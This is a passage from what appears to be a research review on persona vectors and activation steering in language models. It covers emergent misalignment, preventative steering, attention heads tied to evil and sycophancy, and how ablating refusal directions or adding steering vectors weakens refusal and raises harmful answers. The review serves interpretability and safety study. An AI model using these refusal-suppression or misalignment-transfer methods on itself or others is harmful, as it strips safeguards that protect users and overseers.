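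Of eight persona vectors, those for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism moved most, and they moved further as the answers got more wrong. The same three traits stood out in the training data before any fine-tuning, so on this evidence the data seems to have predicted which traits would change most.

The researchers then taught the model one false fact at a time, using two sets of examples. The first came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The second described a world in which the fact was true. The two sets scored about equally on all eight vectors, and both scored higher than matching examples that stated the truth. But the first set made the model more misaligned than the second did for 11 of the 12 facts. The scores therefore distinguished false data from true data but did not predict how much harm the training would do.

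The extent to which the fine-tuned model still represented the true version as true was a better predictor. Across the 12 facts, it correlated with misaligned answers at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The comparison with persona vectors isn't quite fair, because researchers can measure the surviving belief only after training, which is too late for a warning. A correlation across 12 facts doesn't establish the cause either.

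*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a causal test on a Qwen2.5 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction in the most effective band of layers lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. The direction is therefore part of the cause, but about half of the misaligned behavior remained after it was ablated.

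In the same experiment, a direction computed from a different kind of harmful training didn't remove the behavior. This is a little surprising, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained on different narrow datasets end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. The directions may be close but still differ in the part that matters for ablation, or the models in the two studies may differ on this point.

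### Does training on one flaw move the others?

Training often changes character traits that have no obvious connection to the training data. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made models more evil. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took this result as their starting point.

Part of the apparent spread may come from overlap between the vectors. If two persona vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a change of 4 along the first also registers as a change of 2 along the second. When fine-tuning moves dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism together, the network may have changed in three ways, or in one way that affects all three measurements.

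There is still little evidence on how much the vectors for different traits overlap. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six traits of a standard personality model, in chat models with at most 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy vector was most similar to the one for extraversion. It overlapped somewhat with honesty-humility, perhaps because modest people defer to others, and almost not at all with openness or conscientiousness. These results are preliminary and don't include steering experiments.

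Zeng and colleagues tested for interference by adding two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In some pairs of steerable traits, each trait scored over 20 points lower than it had alone. This never happened when one of the pair was a trait the model already showed by default. The traits whose scores dropped may compete for the same later parts of the network. But both vectors were added at full strength, so the combined change could simply have been too large, as in the humor example. Adding one trait vector together with a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

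### Preventing a shift during training

In the fourth use, researchers add the sycophancy vector while fine-tuning a model to keep it from becoming sycophantic. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses this method for comparison, describes adding the vector at one layer, for every token, throughout training and removing it when the model is deployed.

Suppose matching the training answers requires a component of 5 along the persona vector, and the model produces 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model produces the other 4. If researchers add the 4 themselves during training, fine-tuning does not need to change the weights to produce it, and the component returns to 1 when they stop adding the vector.

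In a follow-up, Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues tested it on three models, using training data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. At the highest strength they tried, much of the trait remained:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
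| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

If the model learned the whole trait along one direction, supplying that direction should have prevented nearly all of it. Some of the trait may have remained because the training answers also teach it through other directions. A poorly chosen layer or too low a strength would also have left some of the trait, and Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

Changing the steering strength moved MMLU scores by no more than 2.1 percentage points but changed refusal a great deal. After training on hallucination data without steering, the larger Qwen model fulfilled 91.2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. With the hallucination vector at full strength during training, it fulfilled 6.3%. Most of this drop came at low strengths, where hallucination was still above 96%.

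Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector affects refusal more strongly than hallucination. They also note that the hallucination data seem to weaken refusal on their own, so the vector may mostly have prevented that effect. A score that starts near its ceiling also may not show a moderate change in the underlying tendency. On another benchmark, the same model still complied with around 40% of unsafe requests, so the vector hadn't restored refusal in general. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were small and their direction varied across benchmarks.

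Preventative steering can also have good side effects. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that it raised accuracy on a question-answering test from 40.7% to 48.9%, averaged over five runs. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that the vector may keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely. If so, the vector changes how the model learns in general, as well as how much of one trait it picks up.

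Successful prevention wouldn't locate the trait in any case, because it doesn't show which weights would otherwise have changed.

### Where the vectors come from

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions for evil and flattery in OLMo-3-7B well before chat training, the stage that teaches a model to be a helpful assistant. The model's developers had released versions saved during pretraining, when it learned to predict ordinary text. These early versions don't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who might be cruel or kind, and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

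Working persona vectors could be computed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, but the method only works on a model that already writes coherent text. The evil vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humor had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

The vectors kept changing during training, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Even so, vectors from early in pretraining could steer the finished chat model. A late stage of chat training, which uses preferred and rejected answers, weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors more than any other stage did, but it didn't eliminate them. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of its evil vectors from before the end of pretraining hardly worked on the chat version.

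Chat training can make a model behave well while leaving in place much of what responds to the old direction, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove a disposition. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) interpret persona vectors as directions along which a model selects a character to suit the context. On that reading, the vector determines the character, and the model then uses knowledge and habits from all over the network to produce what that character would say.

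### Is evil one trait?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also classified their examples of evil using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to wounded pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common in the model's evil answers early in pretraining, while wounded pride and idealism stayed rare. For sycophancy, they distinguished emotional validation, accepting the user's premise, and avoiding a problem by being indirect. Indirectness declined during pretraining in OLMo but not in Apertus.

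These counts describe the answers used to build the vectors, so they partly reflect the instructions in the prompts. A comparison of three evil vectors, one computed from descriptions of Alex, one from dialogues and one from stories, is more informative. The vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each made the model more evil in all three formats.

They also brought out different kinds of evil. In OLMo, the description vector produced more wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector produced more sadism, so the same format doesn't bring out the same kind of evil in both models.

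These numbers fit the earlier picture of a shared core with specialized additions fairly well, since that picture gave a cosine of 0.5 when the two parts were equally long. Under that picture, averaging the three vectors should cancel some of the separate parts, so a combined vector of the same length would contain about a fifth more of the core. It should therefore steer better if the core alone produces the steering effect. The researchers' combined vector raised evil scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 for the three separate vectors. This is mild evidence against a single core, though the combined vector was built from pooled answers, and descriptions had yielded far more usable answers than the other formats.

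The word "evil" probably covers several related tendencies that adding one direction can strengthen together. Ablating a vector made from descriptions might still leave much of the evil that appears in dialogue, as happened with different kinds of refusal, but these experiments only added vectors and did not test ablation.

### Three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that write the persona vector, which most persona research doesn't do. They suspected that steering garbles text because it acts on the residual stream, which also carries other information, and that steering those parts directly would garble it less.

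The researchers first computed persona vectors at the inputs and outputs of every attention layer and MLP. In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed nearly constant. Steering that attention layer's output strongly increased the traits, while steering MLP outputs had little effect.

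The output of an attention layer is the sum of what its heads write. If head $i$ contributes $a_i$ to the difference between trait and non-trait answers, and $a$ is the total, then each head's score is

$$s_i = a_i \cdot a, \qquad \sum_i s_i = \lVert a \rVert^2$$

so the scores divide up the squared length of the layer's persona vector. With two heads that contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the scores are 9 and 1, and the first head accounts for 90%.

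In each model, the same three heads stood out for evil, sycophancy, humor, passion and a defeatist persona called "loser". They also stood out for hallucination, the sixth trait tested, except in Qwen, where hallucination depended on three heads in layer 19. Steering these heads individually raised the trait scores.

To test whether such heads are necessary, the researchers prompted the model to adopt each persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Removing random heads did not cause a similar drop in trait scores. But this test removed high-scoring heads from three layers in turn, so it doesn't show that the three heads alone are necessary. The head scores also compare heads only within a layer.

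Steering through the heads did preserve coherence better in most cases. The researchers measured the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. The heads did best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Two of the comparisons show how much the trait mattered:

| Where they steered | Adding humor in Qwen | Adding hallucination in Llama |
|---|---|---|
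| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |

This is some of the best evidence that anything to do with character has a compact implementation, but the compactness may not hold in larger models. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, similar heads were spread over several attention layers.

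### Style or disposition?

Izawa and colleagues call these "Style Modulation Heads", and the name seems accurate. Much the same heads served malice, jokes and enthusiasm, which suggests that they are a common route by which a chosen style reaches the answer, rather than where the disposition to harm people or make puns is held. Disabling them would therefore be a poor way to remove evil, because humor would suffer too.

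In Llama, steering the heads did worse than steering the residual stream only when adding evil, sycophancy or hallucination. When the researchers pushed models toward these traits, steering the heads also sometimes lowered MMLU scores and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. They infer that harmful answers are not just a matter of style and depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning about facts. But subtracting these traits through the heads suppressed them very effectively, so the heads affect more than style.

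How the personas arose complicates both results. In the ablation test, a system prompt told the model which character to play, and the heads may only carry that instruction to the position where the model is writing. Removing them would then stop the model from playing the character, but would not remove a disposition that fine-tuning had built into the weights. The model could still follow general instructions after the heads in layer 20 were removed, which makes it less likely that the heads carry all kinds of instructions, but they may still carry instructions about character.

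A model answering the wallet question can sound friendly while advising someone to keep the cash, or sound like a villain while advising them to return it. A better test would therefore score the advice separately from the tone, to show which of the two the heads control. Repeating the ablation on a model that fine-tuning has made malicious, with no prompt asking for malice, would show whether the heads are needed for the disposition at all.

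## What do the side effects of steering reveal?

Disabling the three attention heads that Izawa and colleagues linked to evil would also weaken the model's humor. Side effects like this bear most directly on separable removal, which requires deleting a behavior without other damage. Entanglement (unintended change in other behaviors or abilities) can arise in several ways, so we can't conclude directly from repeated side effects that the network implements behaviors together, or from nearly unchanged benchmark scores that it implements them separately.

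### Four explanations of a side effect

Making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert, an example that Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use to introduce the problem. At least four things could cause this:

- The direction mixes several concepts. If the concise examples also used simpler words, the mean difference contains simplicity as well as brevity.
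- The behaviors share later components. Some part of the network may set the level of detail, and both brevity and apparent expertise may depend on it.
- The push takes activations outside their normal range, and the damaged text sounds less expert.
- The behaviors are related in meaning. A short answer has less room to show expertise, whoever writes it.

These explanations can be true together, but they predict different results:

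| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed direction | Steer with other directions that make the model equally concise | The loss of expertise varies and sometimes disappears |
| Shared components | Block the later connections that carry the effect on conciseness | The loss of expertise disappears too, whichever direction is used |
| Abnormal activations | Reduce the push to a natural size, and try random directions of the same length | The loss disappears at natural size, and random directions also cause it |
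| Related meaning | Ask for concise answers in the prompt, or compare concise and long answers written by people | The concise answers seem less expert without any steering |

Only the experiment on shared components directly tests whether the network implements the two behaviors together. If a side effect comes from a mixed direction or an abnormal activation, the problem is with the intervention, and a better one might avoid it.

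### Side effects across safety tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, social behavior, reasoning and moral judgment. They steered three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters toward five goals: reducing refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, intrinsic hallucination and extrinsic hallucination. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts a text the model has received, while extrinsic hallucination makes claims that neither the text nor the training data supports.

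Let $y_d$ be the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. If $T$ is the set of datasets for the target and $O$ the set of all the others, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 25%, because the score could have risen by 0.4. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on everything else. The changes are squared, which gives large ones more weight, so a 20-point drop on one of four datasets counts as much as 10-point drops on all four. Squaring also removes the sign, so improvements add to entanglement just as damage does.

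Steering changed social behaviors and normative judgment (moral and political questions) most, regardless of which behavior it targeted. Their average entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and was about 5% in the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2%. Some individual effects were much larger, with scores for social behaviors such as sycophancy falling by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%, and steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

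Some of these behaviors seem to be linked because their meanings are related. Suppressing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic, perhaps because a model that is less likely to decline a request is also less likely to disagree with a user. But suppressing refusal affected explicit bias severely in Llama and negligibly in Qwen. The tests mean the same thing in both models, so related meaning alone can't explain the difference.

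The side effects also depended on how the steering direction was computed. In Llama, two methods each reduced extrinsic hallucination substantially, improving accuracy by roughly 50%. One used the average difference between multiple-choice answers, and it made intrinsic hallucination worse. The other used the direction along which the examples varied most, and it reduced intrinsic hallucination. Since the model and the target were the same, the harmful side effect came from the intervention rather than from an inseparable link between the two kinds of hallucination.

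Siu and colleagues normally discarded steering settings that changed the model's output on ordinary requests too much. Without this filter, steering refusal or hallucination worked better but often more than doubled entanglement. They recovered much of the difference by steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases. This is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the behaviors are separate inside the model, because steering can't cause side effects on prompts where it is turned off.

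They suggest superposition as a possible cause, because features packed into overlapping directions would move together. They present this as an untested hypothesis, and their results don't favor it over the other explanations.

### Which explanation predicts the side effects best?

Ong and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions for a larger sample of behaviors in three models from the Gemma and Qwen families, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their target behavior. They steered with each direction and had a language model score the answers on 67 behaviors, such as conciseness and disclosing uncertainty. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of a direction and a behavior showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

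Abnormal activations are unlikely to explain most of the side effects. The researchers limited the steering strength to a range in which the text didn't degenerate, and random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Side effects also grew roughly linearly with steering strength instead of appearing suddenly at high strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) likewise reports that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together, and that in both models tested, no steering method achieved a better trade-off between the two than prompting. Prompting is a helpful comparison because it produces only activations that can arise from text.

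Ong and colleagues then tested how well different measures predict the side effects of a direction they had not yet tried. The table gives the rank correlations between the predicted and measured effects:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation in the three models |
|---|---|
| Similarity between written descriptions of the behaviors | 0.07–0.10 |
| Cosine between the steering directions | 0.14–0.28 |
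| Overlap between the steering direction and a probe for the other behavior | 0.25–0.34 |
| The same, after estimating how later layers transform the direction | 0.35–0.39 |
| Probe applied to the activation change measured under steering | 0.33–0.45 |
| The same experiment repeated on other prompts | 0.83–0.91 |

The low figure for written descriptions is evidence against related meaning as the explanation, but the test is crude. "Gives long explanations" and "offers help unprompted" share little wording, yet a talkative model will do both. One pattern, mostly a contrast between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. Differences in length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects. In answers written without steering, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6–10% of the variation, so these behaviors vary together more under steering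 than they do without it.

The cosine predicted side effects poorly, partly because it has a single value for each pair of behaviors, while the side effect often depends on which of the two is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. Ong and colleagues conclude that similarity between directions can't reliably predict side effects.

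This doesn't rule out mixed directions, however. Suppose the network reads thoroughness along $a$ and uncertainty along $b$, two perpendicular unit vectors, and the estimated steering directions are

$$v_A = a + 0.5\,b, \qquad v_B = b - 0.5\,a$$

Adding $v_A$ raises uncertainty by 0.5, and adding $v_B$ lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Yet their cosine is zero, because $v_A \cdot v_B = -0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. Both side effects come entirely from imperfect estimates, and comparing the two steering directions can't detect them. A probe for each behavior could, which may be why probes predicted better than cosines.

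Predictions improved again when the researchers modeled how later layers transform the direction. They used ordinary text to fit a linear map $W$ from the activations at the steered layer to those a few layers later, and predicted the effect of direction $v$ on a behavior with probe $r$ as $Wv \cdot r$. For the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, this gave the right sign 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. So processing in later layers influences the side effects, as one would expect if behaviors share later components. But $W$ may also reflect which features often occur together in ordinary text, and the researchers didn't trace or block any components.

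The 67 behaviors also moved along the equivalent of only about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the data. This could happen because the effects of steering pass through a few shared routes in the later layers. It could also happen because the directions share a component, for example if the prompts that express a behavior usually also invite a fuller answer. Removing the elaborate-versus-terse component from every direction and steering again would help distinguish between these explanations.

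All the scores depend on the judge. A second language model agreed with it closely, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of fifteen main behaviors. Some individual side effects are therefore less certain to exist than the statistics suggest.

### A better refusal direction costs less

When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, TruthfulQA was the benchmark that suffered. Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the test in seven models and compared the difference-in-means direction with one they had optimized by training:

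| Model | Untouched | Difference-in-means direction ablated | Optimized direction ablated | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

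The optimized direction avoided about 40% of the loss on average. Ablating either direction suppressed refusal about equally well, so a weaker intervention doesn't explain the smaller loss. Part of the original loss therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction, as the mixed-direction explanation predicts. Almost half of the 8-point drop in Gemma 2 2B was avoidable, but a developer who saw only the full drop might have concluded that refusal and truthfulness were inseparable.

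The remaining 60% is harder to interpret. Refusal and truthfulness may overlap, since correcting a misconception and declining a request both involve not going along with the user. Or an even better direction might remove more of the loss. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers increased the training penalty for changing answers to harmless requests. At first, this reduced the average loss over four benchmarks with little effect on the control of refusal, but past a certain point, control dropped sharply. This suggests a limit to how far a single direction can separate refusal from everything else in that model, or at least a limit to what this kind of training can find.

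The optimized direction wasn't better on every test. Ablating it lowered Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 for the difference-in-means direction. In Llama, ablating the optimized direction raised the score on school mathematics from 63.5 to 66.2, which is also a side effect, though a beneficial one.

### Taking a side effect out of the vector

Steering toward unrelated, harmless concepts can also weaken refusal. If such a vector includes a component that acts against refusal, removing that component should restore refusal and preserve the intended effect.

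*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tried this by removing the part of each steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. This consistently shrank the effect on safety, which is direct evidence that part of the effect came from a mixed direction. In the same study, vectors that overlapped more with the refusal direction tended to change refusal more. Ong and colleagues found no such relation for their directions, so a low cosine with the refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

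Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, trained a direction to remove from steering vectors instead of using the known refusal direction. They steered three models toward corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to adversarial requests. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering raised the average rate of harmful answers from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the refusal direction lowered it to 18.8%, and removing the learned direction lowered it to 7.5%. The intended effect averaged 88% to 113% of its original size, depending on the model.

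They conclude that the harmful and useful components of a steering vector are largely separable. The results support this in the practical sense that a model can have the intended effect without the side effect. They are less convincing as evidence that the original vector contained a distinct harmful component, because removing a learned direction can also add something new. Let the intended behavior lie along the first coordinate and refusal along the second. A steering vector of $(1, 0)$ has no component along refusal at all. Removing its component along the unit vector $(0.28, -0.96)$ gives

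$$(1, 0) - 0.28\,(0.28, -0.96) \approx (0.92, 0.27)$$

The new vector keeps 92% of the intended push and also pushes toward refusal. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, since both Qwen models ended up giving fewer harmful answers than they had without steering. The training objective also rewarded extra refusal. The test would have been stronger if the objective had stopped rewarding refusal once it reached the unsteered level.

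The separation also depended on the requirement to preserve the intended effect. When Li and Kasneci dropped this requirement for corrigibility in Llama, removing the learned direction reversed the intended effect, and the change in the behavior score went from +1.68 to −1.34.

Even behaviors that share components may be separable. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) looks for attention heads involved in both refusal and hallucination, then uses a sparse autoencoder to split their outputs into latents and identify those specific to refusal. Deleting a shared head would affect both behaviors, but changing some of its latents might affect only one. Shared heads are therefore evidence that deleting whole components can't remove one behavior without affecting the other, but weaker evidence that finer changes can't.

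### Can steering cause broad misalignment?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on wrong answers had this effect in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could have the same broad effect without changing the model's weights.

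For each of six models, researchers fine-tuned a copy on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added the resulting vector to the original model's activations and gave the model harmful requests unrelated to programming. They counted an answer as misaligned only if one judge found it harmful and another found it coherent, to exclude garbled text.

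In all six models, steering produced more misaligned answers than either the unsteered model or the fine-tuned copy gave. In Llama 3.1 8B, the copy gave misaligned answers to under 1% of the requests in one benchmark, while the steered original did so for about 20%. The steered answers also contained less irrelevant code. A vector for bad programming therefore appears to have the side effect of making a model generally harmful.

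As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on secure code and computed a vector in the same way. Steering with it produced no misaligned answers, and almost all the answers were coherent. So the effect doesn't come just from fine-tuning on code and adding the resulting vector. But the researchers didn't match the two vectors in length, and a shorter vector might have had less effect regardless of its direction.

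The size of the steering vector mattered. In a separate test on the same Qwen model, a vector as large as the average difference between the two models produced one misaligned answer to 313 requests. A larger one produced 117. At the largest size tested, the number fell to zero, but only four answers were still coherent, so the model hadn't become safe again. The broad effect therefore appeared at sizes larger than the average change from fine-tuning. This is consistent with abnormal activations being part of the explanation, although scaling up the vector may also just amplify a tendency it already carries.

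More importantly, the vector summarizes everything that fine-tuning changed on those requests, not just the tendency to write insecure code. Fine-tuning had already made most of the copies broadly misaligned, so adding the vector may have transferred that misalignment to the original model. The experiment shows that a steering vector can transfer broad misalignment, but it doesn't show that whatever controls insecure code in a model also controls harmful behavior in general.

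A cleaner test would compute a direction for insecure code in the original model, without using a fine-tuned copy. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study that came closer to this. In that study, vectors trained to make a model write vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cao and colleagues also cite a study that found little spread between domains, so the evidence is mixed.

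Their benchmarks also measure something slightly different from what "emergent misalignment" usually means. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse harmful requests while expressing disturbing views in open-ended conversation, a distinction the researchers themselves draw. The experiment mainly shows that the vector weakened refusal across many subjects, which could happen if the vector included a component that suppresses refusal. Removing that component and then asking the model open-ended questions would show whether any broader effect remained.

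### What small benchmark losses leave open

A side effect can come from a poor direction or from steering too strongly, even if the steered behavior and the affected one share no implementation. But small losses on benchmarks don't show that the steered behavior is cleanly separate from others.

In *SteeringSafety*, someone who tested only reasoning would have seen entanglement below 2% and missed the large changes in sycophancy and moral judgment. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) similarly reports that some steering settings chosen to preserve scores on a protected set of benchmarks still damaged abilities outside that set. In an extreme case, persona steering left MMLU scores steady but made the text incoherent.

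A benchmark can't show much loss when the unmodified model already scores near chance. In Wollschläger and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Gemma 2 2B scored 30.5 on MMLU, where guessing among four answers would give 25. Ablation could have considerably damaged the model's knowledge while lowering that score by only a few points.

Tests can also miss side effects by chance. If ablating a direction damages 5% of a model's abilities and a researcher tests ten abilities at random, the probability of missing all the damage is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Real benchmarks mostly test abilities that have a single right answer rather than a random sample, so they may be even less likely to detect changes in tone, judgment or willingness to disagree.

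Published directions may also have smaller side effects than typical ones, because researchers select them partly for that. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure to Qwen 2.5 7B, only one candidate both induced refusal reliably and had small enough side effects. Because the procedure selects for small side effects, finding them in that candidate isn't independent evidence that refusal is separate from other behaviors.

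A side effect would suggest that a behavior's implementation is entangled with other abilities if it appeared across several directions that control the behavior equally well, with steering kept to a natural size, and disappeared when researchers blocked the later connections that carry the intended effect. Finding a direction that controls the behavior on new prompts without changing a wide range of abilities that weren't used to choose it would be evidence for separation, though researchers would still have to rule out backup components.
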